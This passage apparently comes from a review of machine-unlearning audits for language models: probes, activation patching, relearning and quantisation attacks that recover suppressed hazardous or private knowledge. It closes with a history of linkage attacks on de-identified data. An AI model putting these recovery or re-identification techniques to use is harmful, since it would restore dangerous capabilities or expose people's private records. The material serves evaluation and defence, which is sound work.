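In one run of the gradient method with a retain set, the model's direct answers got steadily worse as unlearning continued, but the auditors could recover more and more information from its probabilities. A developer who checked only the answers would have wrongly concluded that the unlearning was working.

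Preference optimisation also left most of the information readable. When the auditors looked past the refusals, the average error on years of birth in DeepSeek-7B fell from 82% to 3%, and on blood types from 85% to 10%. Social insurance numbers were harder to recover, and the error on them fell from 53% to 33%.

NPO resisted better, as the same kind of reading reduced its errors only slightly, although its direct answers had been less wrong to begin with. For years of birth, their error was only 55%. NPO's fading push may explain the difference, since it gives training less reason to drive the correct characters to the very bottom. But NPO did not remove everything. When the auditors listed the model's most likely postcodes, the best match was closer to the truth than the best match among the same number of random guesses, for all lists of ten or more.

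The strongest part of the design is the comparison with a reference model that Hu and colleagues retrained on the same profiles without the forget set. The clamp experiments lack this control. Reading the reference model's probabilities in the same way did not change its errors on postcodes or social insurance numbers. Its errors on blood types and years of birth changed slightly in opposite directions, as expected from chance in a small sample. Since the method recovered nothing from a model that was never trained on the values, what it recovered from the unlearned models must have come from their training.

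The control is unusually clean because the invented values were random, so a model could not infer one person's postcode from another's. Real records contain patterns that could let a retrained model guess some values correctly.

Hu and colleagues also tried different learning rates and found settings that defeated their audit. In several of these, the model had also lost much of its knowledge of the other people, and in one case nearly all of it. Low recovery is therefore meaningful only if a check shows that the model still works.

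The results apply to feature ablation only by analogy. A strongly negative clamp can also push the probability of a correct answer close to zero, so it might leave a similar trace in the output probabilities. The same audit could test this with little change, because it needs only the clamped model's probabilities and a reference model. A service that returns only text would hide those probabilities from its users, but not from its developers.

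### Reading the activations

Information may be present in a model's earlier layers without reaching its output probabilities, which come from the last step of the computation. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Lynch, Guo and colleagues examined a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. On easy two-option questions, probes could read the right answer from this version's activations as accurately as from the original model's.

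A probe's accuracy in one model does not show how much unlearning removed. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare the activations before and after. Let Y be 1 if a text belonged to the forget set and 0 if it did not. They split the information about Y in the original model's activations, B, into two parts:

I(Y; B) = unlearned + residual

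The mutual information I(Y; B) measures, in bits, how much the activations B reveal about Y. The unlearned part of this information is available only from the original model. The residual part is available from both models, so it has survived the unlearning. With equal numbers of texts in and out of the forget set, the total is at most one bit.

On TOFU, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, while a retrained reference model scored 0.002. The three methods ranked in the same order on a Gemma and a Qwen model. The near-zero reference score suggests that the probes were not just picking up differences in style between the two groups of texts.

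This audit tests whether the activations reveal that a text was in the forget set, not whether they reveal what the text said. Membership in the set can itself be sensitive, for example if the set contains the records of a clinic's patients, but learning that someone was a patient doesn't necessarily reveal their diagnosis.

Goel and colleagues suggest that a residual close to zero could serve as a certificate of unlearning, while acknowledging that they cannot provide certified guarantees. This seems too optimistic, because they estimate the residual with simple linear probes, which give only a lower bound. A low score may therefore mean only that the probe was too weak, although a high score is a reliable sign that information remains.

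In one experiment, Samanta and colleagues kept training the toy networks on the other features, which shrank B's contribution until a linear probe was right only about 51% of the time when comparing inputs with and without B. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, was still right about 72% of the time, so some information about B remained. Adding a little random noise to the activations reduced this probe's accuracy to chance too, which shows that the remaining signal was fragile.

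Language models show a similar gap between weak and strong probes. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder for each layer to write out answers from the activations, using one part of the forget set for training and another for testing. They recovered substantial information from unlearned models on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and they support this result with mathematical bounds on how much information activations can hold that outputs do not reveal. In one example from a news article, three unlearned models dated a 2005 event to 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders at an intermediate layer of each model gave the correct year. RMU had looked robust to linear probes, but these decoders revealed severe leakage, so its low residual in the membership audit may not mean that the information was removed.

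A trained decoder brings back the earlier worry in a milder form, since some of what it produces may come from its own training. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, avoid training anything. They take activations from the unlearned model and insert them into the original model, which still knows the forgotten facts and can make use of any trace of them. Then they measure how much less likely the original model becomes to give the right answer. They do the same with activations from a retrained reference model. For one layer, the score is

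erasure = (drop with unlearned activations) / (drop with retrained activations)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The overall score is a weighted average across the layers where the retrained activations cause a noticeable drop. If the unlearned model still carries the fact, the original model barely suffers and the score is near 0. A score of 1 means that the unlearned activations help no more than those of a model that never saw the fact.

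In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the score roughly matched the share of the forget set left out of training. It was 0.15 when a tenth was left out and 0.50 when half was. Across 60 further models, half of them trained on the forget set, it separated the two groups better than any of the 19 other measures that Lee and colleagues tried. They then used 150 unlearned models to check that the score stays stable when the models are compressed or trained a little further. Their eight unlearning methods do not include feature ablation, but one could apply the same design to activations taken after a clamp to find out whether they still contain the answer, without steering the model towards it.

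### When the retrained model is restored as well

Retrained reference models do not always give such a clean result. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders on image classifiers that were supposed to forget one class, such as birds. They first identified the features specific to that class. Ablating these features in the original classifier cut accuracy on the class by 83 to 99 percentage points and changed accuracy on other classes by less than one point, which is excellent targeting by the standards of ordinary ablation tests.

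They then applied 12 unlearning methods and tried to restore the class. For each image, they moved the class features in the unlearned model towards their values in the original model, and well beyond them. With two of the methods, accuracy on birds went from 0% to 100% at every layer they tested. They conclude that most of the methods suppress the class rather than delete it.

But one of the 12 methods was retraining on the other nine classes, and the restoration worked there too, raising accuracy on birds from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the classifier having started from a model trained on a very large image collection, which gave it plenty of opportunity to learn what birds look like. That is plausible, and it shows that retraining only the last stage is a poor standard for judging whether a model has forgotten something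 it learned at an earlier stage.

The intervention itself may also have supplied some of the recovered information. The restored values came from the original classifier's response to the same image, so they carried information about whether it showed a bird. The retrained classifier had never seen an image labelled as a bird during this stage, yet it chose that label almost every time. A high restoration rate is weak evidence of suppression when the method gets the same result from a model that should have nothing to restore.

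Only one method, which resets whole layers of the network, stayed at 0% throughout. Jang and colleagues count this as effective deletion. However, the reset layers may just no longer respond to the features the researchers put back, in which case the earlier layers could still contain those features.

Developers may be tempted to train their models to pass an audit of activations. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports an experiment that did this with a score for how accessible forgotten knowledge is inside a model. Before any such training, the score predicted how quickly a model would recover the knowledge if trained further, though not which facts would return. Training the model to lower the score worked, but the model then recovered more of the knowledge when it was trained further.

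## Experiments that recover removed information by further training

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without a run-time clamp, and this takes no further training. The clamp may also fail on a hosted model that customers can fine-tune, because the autoencoder learned its directions from the original model's activations and fine-tuning could shift knowledge into directions that the clamp does not touch. Methods such as CRISP write the change into the weights, so an attacker has to undo it, and the protection depends on how much training that takes.

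Very little further training was enough to recover information removed by the standard methods of 2024. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which RMU lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on just five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. Five examples cannot contain the answers to the about 400 extra questions the model then got right, so the model must still have held most of that knowledge.

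### Training on some facts and testing on others

Larger relearning tests are harder to interpret. Facts about one topic are often connected, so training on some of them may teach a model other facts that it had truly lost. There is also no obvious standard for how fast a model should relearn information that really was removed.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids both problems. They start from a strict definition. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of the trained model and U the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the answer if

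I(U(θ); Y) = 0

which means that the unlearned weights reveal nothing about the answer. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true year had been 1949, the unlearned weights should not differ in any predictable way. Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack.

The developer gathers independent facts, so that someone who knew all but one could not guess the last. The dates of unrelated events nearly meet this condition. The developer splits the facts at random into two groups, T and V, and unlearns both. The attacker then trains the unlearned model on T and tests it on V. Training on T cannot teach the model the facts in V, but it can reverse a general tendency to withhold such facts, because the unlearning covered both groups. If the model then answers questions about V better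 than a guesser would, the unlearned model must still have contained the answers.

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with dated events of the twentieth century, MMLU exam questions, WMDP questions with the overlaps removed, and invented birthdays. T had 628 questions and V had 157. They unlearned the facts as plain text but trained and tested on multiple-choice questions, since a method should remove the fact and not just one way of stating it. Their measure is

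recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, training on T restored high accuracy on the forgotten dates.

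A recovery rate of 88% overstates the share of facts that came back, because the ratio includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8% after further training. Subtracting 25 points for guessing from both scores lowers the rate to 79%. A model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate of 42% by guessing.

Because the birthdays were invented, Deeb and Roger could check whether training on T teaches a model the facts in V. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T, not far above guessing. They also tested whether the attack recovers knowledge that is certainly still in the model. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the birthdays from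 98% to 35%, and training on T raised it back to 83%.

No such never-taught model exists for the real-world facts, and multiple-choice questions often contain clues to the answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of WMDP-Bio questions right. If training on T teaches a model that rule, both scores in the ratio rise, and the recovery rate moves towards 100% even if the model remembers none of the removed facts. Length cannot explain the result for the dated events, though, because the answer options are years, which are all the same length.

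A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, in which case training on T would not uncover V. When the model had learned the birthdays by fine-tuning, recovery was below 35% for two of the three methods. Benchmarks such as TOFU also teach their invented facts by fine-tuning, so they may make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

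### When a test teaches the answers

Feng and colleagues argue that many other tests add new information to the model. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, even though it had no earlier knowledge of these authors to recover. An auditor who saw the same gain in an unlearned model might mistake it for recovered knowledge and wrongly conclude that the unlearning had failed.

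They attribute the gain to hidden correlations in the benchmark. It has ten questions for each author, so questions about one author may have ended up on both sides of the split. The model may also have learned to recognize wrong options by how they were written. In either case, a relearning test on TOFU needs a comparison with a model that was never trained on these authors.

Tests can also miss knowledge that a model still has. When Feng and colleagues took the most probable option letter as the model's answer, fine-tuning restored unlearned models to roughly their original accuracy on WMDP-Bio. When they compared the probabilities of the options' full text instead, accuracy did not recover in the same way, particularly in models unlearned with NPO. An auditor who used only the second scoring method could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

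They propose two principles for future tests. "Minimal information injection" means an evaluation should add as little information to the model as possible, ideally within a declared budget. "Downstream task awareness" means it should cover the ways people will use the model, including free-form answers. Deeb and Roger's design does well on the first principle, but it scores only multiple-choice answers.

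### Why suppressed knowledge comes back so fast

One explanation is that unlearning leaves the original knowledge in place and adds something that counteracts it. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured each neuron's influence on a correct answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. A positive result means the neuron makes the answer more likely. Real removal should reduce these positive influences. The methods they tested mostly increased negative influences instead, so the neurons that supported the answer were still largely intact. Clamping a feature to a strongly negative value works in much the same way.

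They then unlearned facts about celebrities in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model until its accuracy on them was 0%. Training on a tenth of those facts raised accuracy on the others to 68% after gradient ascent and 53% after RMU, but only 18% after NPO. Accuracy rose to 48% after gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and adding a penalty on new negative influences reduced this to 15%. Some of this recovery may be guesswork, since a celebrity's name can reveal their country.

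Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at whole activations. They computed the principal components of the activations for the forgotten text, which are directions at right angles to each other, ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mainly changed the few dominant directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along these, but much less of the change along the minor ones. In a simplified model of training, they derive

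share reversed along direction k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² t)

where σₖ² is the variance along the direction, t is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time the attacker has reversed 90% of the change along the first, only about 2.3% of the change along the other has gone. Many texts share the dominant directions, so training on almost any related text pushes the activations back along them.

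Ordinary autoencoders also favour high-variance directions, so weight changes guided by their features may be especially easy to reverse. Xiao and colleagues did not test feature-based methods.

### Unlearning that resists relearning

The proposed remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so training should change those directions little. MCU worked best with an earlier technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which filters dominant directions out of the weight updates. The base method was MLP Breaking, which trains the outputs of MLP layers to be at right angles to the original outputs.

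Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B. The first number in each cell below is the accuracy after unlearning, and the second is the accuracy on V after training on T, both in percent. Accuracy is the average probability the model gives to the correct option, so guessing scores 25%.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dated events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
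| RMU | 28.7, 54.6 | 26.7, 49.8 | 33.0, 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3, 55.8 | 29.9, 58.8 | 27.0, 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2, 37.2 | 22.1, 29.7 | 32.7, 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9, 31.6 | 22.8, 26.4 | 25.9, 30.9 |

The combined method kept the model's MMLU score within about a point of the original 65.1%. The 88% recovery found in 2024 is therefore no longer typical of the best methods, although RMU still fails this test.

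Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Adding MCU to RMU without CIR lowered the relearned cybersecurity score only from 54.6% to 53.9%. Sharpness-aware minimisation, an older technique that steers training toward flatter minima, did better than MCU on cybersecurity when combined with CIR (a relearned score of 28.5%), but worse on the other two subjects. V contains only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions. The researchers also chose how many directions to remove partly by how well the model withstood this attack, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

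They also tested an attack in which the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations on T. Nobody with the original model would need to do this, but the defence should be weakest against it. Accuracy on V rose only to 28.7% for cybersecurity and 28.0% for biology.

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, report similar resistance with another method, JensUn, and with questions whose answers are much harder to guess. Their dataset has 100 open-ended questions about five niche historical topics, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. They count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every one of 15 paraphrases of the question, both when it is asked alone and when it follows a few unrelated questions with answers. By this measure, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could answer 76% of the questions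 before unlearning and none afterwards.

JensUn trains the model to reply "No idea" to the forgotten questions and to keep its original output distribution on the retain set. It measures the distance from each target with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the more usual Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If q is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the refusal, the total size of the gradient at the model's output is

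KL: 2(1 − q)

Jensen–Shannon: q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q)

A model that knows the answer initially gives the refusal a very low probability, q. When q is 0.001, the KL gradient is about 2 and the Jensen–Shannon gradient about 0.007. JensUn therefore makes small updates at first and does less damage to the rest of the model, which lets developers continue the unlearning for longer. An attacker who trained the model on the retain set recovered 23% of the forgotten answers after 200 steps of unlearning and 3% after 400 steps.

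In a harder test, the attacker trained on all the forgotten questions from two of the five topics. The model answered 3 of the 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Training on 10 of the 20 questions about the Salem witch trials restored the answer to one of the other 10.

This is the best evidence so far that unlearning can withstand an attacker who already has part of the material. But the original model probably knew only about 46 of those 60 answers, so the nine recovered are about a fifth of what it knew. With only 60 questions, the true recovery rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 26%. Some of the nine may be lucky guesses, since a model gets many attempts at each question.

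Singh and colleagues used a single learning rate in their standard attack, so an attacker who tried more settings might recover more. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, and recovered the facts by searching through many learning rates and training lengths.

These results also don't show that the facts have left the weights. JensUn trains the model to give a fixed reply, and very durable suppression would produce the same scores. Inserting the unlearned model's activations into the original model, as Lee, Kim and Jo did for other unlearning methods, could help distinguish suppression from removal.

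### Recovery by rounding the weights

Removed information can return without further training if the model is quantised, which means storing its weights at lower precision so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. Unlearning may change each weight only slightly, and rounding can cancel the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.3 in both cases.

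Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantisation restored knowledge that several unlearning methods had removed. After 400 steps of unlearning, their own model still answered none of the forgotten questions when quantised to 8-bit or 4-bit precision. Developers should test quantised versions of every unlearned model they publish, because users routinely quantise models and could undo the unlearning by accident.

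### Never learning the material

If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version used a classifier in the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that the blocklist would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

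The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on threat-related questions, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles the activations for harmful text.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Filtering therefore helps protect information only as long as the attacker cannot find it elsewhere.

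More recent work suggests that a little further training can also undo filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about a billion parameters on web text after removing the documents most closely related to medicine. They then trained each model on medical articles from PubMed and counted the tokens it needed to predict unseen articles as well as an unfiltered model. After filtering alone, the largest model needed only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

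This is consistent with the 305 million tokens reported in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested knowledge of specific facts in a larger model. Predicting medical prose also depends on style and vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly. A stated amount of retraining therefore means little unless the developer also states what the attacker is trying to recover.

Glarou and Jaggi's own method uses some of the removed documents as negative examples, taking one step of gradient ascent on medical text after every 50 ordinary training steps. This raised the number of tokens that the largest model needed to relearn the removed information to 2.09 million, while applying RMU to the filtered model after pretraining raised it only to 0.15 million. The advantage over filtering alone grew from about threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01%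 of the text used to pretrain the model, so an attacker with access to medical articles could easily train on that much.

Filtering also depends on finding the harmful documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that tolerates labelling mistakes by controlling where the model stores what it learns. The developer reserves some weights for the dangerous topic. The whole network processes every text, but text labelled as dangerous updates only the reserved weights, which the developer removes after training. Unlabelled dangerous text still tends to affect mainly those weights. In earlier work with a related method, gradient routing, removal still worked when only half of the harmful examples were labelled, while filtering failed.

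There is more reason to expect ablation to work after localised training, because the developer decides in advance where the knowledge should go. With feature ablation, the developer has to find the knowledge after training and may miss other copies. But localised training only partly localises unlabelled text, so some of the knowledge may still reach the weights that remain.

Filtering and localised training both require the developer to know before training what the model must not learn, so neither can meet a later deletion request unless the developer retrains the model. Distillation can start from an existing model. The developer first applies unlearning to that model, then trains a new, randomly initialised network to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. If those outputs don't express the knowledge, the new network has little opportunity to learn it, and the developer can discard the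 old weights along with any traces in them.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites work in which a network distilled from an unlearned model matched one trained only on harmless data. The evidence on durability is limited. O'Brien and colleagues describe a 2025 proof of concept by Lee and colleagues (a different group from Lee, Kim and Jo) that used models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps. O'Brien and colleagues used 20 times as many steps in their own test of filtering.

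Distillation could also copy traces of the forgotten information. Hu and colleagues were able to read forgotten postcodes from a model's output probabilities, and a new network trained to match those probabilities on the same questions might inherit the postcodes. Developers could reduce this risk by leaving such questions out of the distillation data, but they would still have to train a whole new network.

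## The record of de-identified data and linkage attacks

For decades, hospitals, companies and statistical agencies have relied on de-identification, the removal of names and other direct identifiers, to protect the people in the records they publish. In a linkage attack, an attacker identifies those people by matching the records with auxiliary information, which is anything the attacker already knows or can look up.

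### The governor's medical records

In the 1990s, the agency that bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees gave researchers the records of about 135,000 employees and family members, and sold a copy to industry. It believed the data were anonymous. The records had no names but listed nearly a hundred attributes for each medical visit, including the patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex.

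Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes buying the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. The list gave each voter's name, birth date, sex, and ZIP code, and the last three also appeared in the de-identified medical records. William Weld, then the state's governor, lived in Cambridge. Six people on the list had his birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men, Weld, lived in his ZIP code, which was enough to identify his medical record.

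Five invented hospital records show how the matching works:

| Record | ZIP code | Birth date | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02138 | 4 March 1961 | F | asthma |
| 2 | 02138 | 4 March 1961 | M | diabetes |
| 3 | 02139 | 4 March 1961 | F | depression |
| 4 | 02139 | 19 September 1974 | M | hepatitis |
| 5 | 02139 | 19 September 1974 | M | asthma |

Suppose the voter list includes Ann Reed, a woman born on 4 March 1961 who lives in 02138. Her birth date matches records 1, 2 and 3. Her sex rules out record 2 and her ZIP code rules out record 3, so the attacker concludes that she has asthma. Carl Moss, a man born on 19 September 1974 who lives in 02139, matches records 4 and 5, so the attacker learns only that he has hepatitis or asthma.

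ZIP code, birth date and sex form a quasi-identifier, a set of attributes that may identify a person in combination although none does so alone.

The attacker could be wrong about Ann Reed, because record 1 could belong to another woman in 02138 who has the same birth date but is not registered to vote. The same doubt applied to Weld, since the voter list left out everyone in Cambridge who had not registered.

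### How many people are unique

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that ZIP code, sex and full birth date were probably enough to single out 87% of the US population (216 million of 248 million people). The figure was 53% with town instead of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

The famous 87% figure is probably too high. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not fully explain the gap without details of Sweeney's method, but he suspected that part of it came from the 1990 census data for ZIP codes, which grouped ages into broad bands.

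Golle's own method is easy to check. The census gives the number of people of each sex and age in a ZIP code, but not their birthdays. If n of them were born in the same year and births are spread evenly over 365 days, the expected share who have a birthday to themselves is

share unique = (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹

With 100 such people, about 76% are unique. With 200, about 58% still are.

Coarser data protects people much better. Golle found that only 4.2% of the population was unique by ZIP code, sex, and month and year of birth, and 0.2% by ZIP code, sex, and year of birth.

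To name someone from a unique record, an attacker must also find that person in a source that has names, so the share of people named can be lower than the share with unique records. In a later attack, Sweeney's team examined the profiles of 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, which publishes people's DNA data. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that about 579 of them had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team named 241 of these, or 42%, using voter lists and other public records. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, counting nicknames and variants of first names as matches.

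Adding more attributes quickly makes people unique. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, trained a statistical model to estimate how common any combination of attributes is, even when the published data covers a small part of the population. If a person drawn at random has the combination with probability p, and the population has n people, then

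chance of being unique = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

chance that a match is correct = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np)

For Weld, the model gave a 58% chance of being unique and a 77% chance that Sweeney had found the right record. The second number is higher because an attacker choosing between two or three candidates will sometimes pick the right one. If the insurance data had also shown that he had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

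The paper is best known for the claim that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. That figure comes from a model of the Massachusetts population and assumes that the attacker knows all 15 attributes of the target. Few attackers would know that much about a stranger, but an employer, an insurer or a data broker might.

### Search logs, film ratings and places

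Later attacks used data that few publishers would have thought of as a quasi-identifier, unlike birth dates and ZIP codes, which look like identifying details.

In the summer of 2006, the internet company AOL published three months of web searches for researchers. According to the World Privacy Forum (2006), a privacy group, the release contained 21,011,340 new queries from 657,426 accounts. AOL had replaced each user name with a number, so each account's searches stayed linked.

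Barbaro and Zeller (2006), in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, traced one of these numbers for the *New York Times*. The user had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular subdivision, and several people with the surname Arnold. The searches led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that she had made them.

At that point, AOL knew of no other user who had been identified, though several bloggers claimed to have identified some. *Privacy breach spurs AOL shake-up* (Jesdanun, 2006) reported that some queries contained Social Security numbers, so many of the other users were still exposed. AOL took the data down and apologised, but copies kept circulating.

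Arnold's case also shows that an attacker can find the right person and still draw the wrong conclusion. Her searches included "hand tremors" and "bipolar", but she said she often looked up illnesses for worried friends.

Netflix released 100,480,507 film ratings by 480,189 subscribers the same year, for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed all customer details, leaving only the ratings and their dates. Netflix said even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify their records in the data, because it had published only a small sample and had altered some of it.

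Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. Their program gives every record a score for how well it fits what the attacker knows about the target. Rarely watched films count for more. The weight of a film is

weight = 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated it)

so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The program names a match only if the best score beats the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise it reports that the person is probably not in the data, which deals with the objection that Netflix had published only a sample.

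They tested whether the program could find a subscriber's full record from a few of its ratings. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two of the eight were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. Without any dates, six correct ratings out of eight singled out 84% of subscribers if the films were outside the 500 most rated.

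A short proof explains why the size of the dataset gives so little protection. Suppose the attacker knows m randomly chosen facts about the target, and a record that differs substantially from the target's agrees with each fact with probability less than 1 − δ. In a dataset of N records, the expected number of wrong records that agree with all m facts is then less than

N(1 − δ)ᵐ

If δ is 0.5, each new fact at least halves this number. With Netflix's 480,189 records, 26 facts bring it below 0.01, and a dataset twice as large would need only one more fact. The experiments needed far fewer facts because most subscribers' records do not closely resemble anyone else's.

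Narayanan and Shmatikov linked the data to real names on a much smaller scale. They compared it with public ratings on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), whose terms of service limited them to a few dozen users. They found two matches, with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next candidate's. Nobody confirmed the matches, but gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. One of the two matched records also contained strong hints about the person's politics and religion that were absent from their public ratings.

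Location data is just as distinctive. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) examined 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people, with names removed. Four points, each consisting of an hour and the area around a phone mast, were enough to single out 95% of them. The researchers took these points from the records themselves and did not link them to outside data, so they named nobody. But an attacker could get four such points from a few dated social media posts.

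Adding more people to a location dataset also does little to prevent re-identification. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021), three location points singled out 98% of people in a dataset of 100,000 and 93% in a dataset of a million. Two points still singled out 69% of people in the larger dataset.

### Rebuilding the census from its tables

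The US Census Bureau publishes counts for small areas, such as the number of residents of each sex in an age group. For its main 2010 tables, it withheld the individual records. The Bureau tested whether an attacker could work out these records, and began publishing the results in 2019.

Each table rules out some possible sets of residents. If a block has three residents with a mean and median age of 30, and another table gives the youngest as 20, the oldest must be 40. The Bureau combined billions of published counts in this way and reconstructed a record of age, sex, race, ethnicity and block for every resident. It then joined these records to commercial databases containing names and addresses.

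The Bureau checked the results against the confidential census returns and confirmed the identities of about 52 million people, or 17% of the population. An outsider without those returns could not have known which matches were right. Some demographers objected that many of the matches would occur by chance, since anyone can guess the ages and sexes of many residents of an ordinary block. The Bureau still thought the risk serious enough to adopt differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise, for the 2020 census.

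### k-anonymity and the attack it left open

Sweeney responded to linkage attacks with a rule called k-anonymity. The publisher decides which attributes an attacker could look up elsewhere. Every combination of their values in the release must appear in at least k records. To achieve this, the publisher makes values less precise or leaves them out.

In the invented hospital table, the publisher could shorten every ZIP code to 0213*, keep only the year of birth and delete the sex column. Records 1, 2 and 3 would then look the same apart from their diagnoses, and so would records 4 and 5. The table would be 2-anonymous, and the attacker could no longer tell which of the first three records belonged to Ann Reed.

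But an attacker may not need to know which record belongs to the person they are looking for. In Sweeney's example of a 2-anonymous table of eleven patients, two are Black women born in 1965 whose ZIP codes start with 0213, and both have hypertension. Anyone who knows that such a woman is in the table learns her diagnosis, because k-anonymity limits how precisely an attacker can locate a record but doesn't require the matching records to have different diagnoses.

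*l-Diversity* (Machanavajjhala et al., 2006) proposed closing this gap by requiring every group of matching records to contain at least l well-represented values of the sensitive attribute, which in the simplest version means l different values. Records 4 and 5 pass with l = 2, since one patient has hepatitis and the other asthma. But a colleague who knows that Carl Moss does not have asthma can still work out that he has hepatitis.

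An attacker can also learn probabilities from the groups. Suppose 1% of the patients in a table have HIV, but half of those in one group do. The group passes the test with l = 2 because it contains two different values, yet an attacker who places someone in it can raise that person's estimated chance of having HIV from 1% to 50%.

Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007) addressed this in *t-Closeness* by requiring the distribution of the sensitive attribute in every group to be within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. For a yes-or-no attribute, the distance is the difference between the two proportions, which is 0.49 in the HIV example. A strict limit of 0.05 would forbid that group, but it would also hide most of the relationship between the disease and age or place of residence, which may be what medical researchers want to study.

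All three rules depend on the publisher choosing the right quasi-identifier, which Sweeney stated as an explicit assumption. She also wrote that a data holder typically cannot guarantee that every inference about identity is prevented, because it cannot consider every possible attack in advance. Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that the assumption fails for data like the Netflix ratings. A colleague might mention any film, so the films that identify someone differ from one subscriber to the next. Making thousands of columns imprecise enough to create groups of matching records would destroy the data's value.

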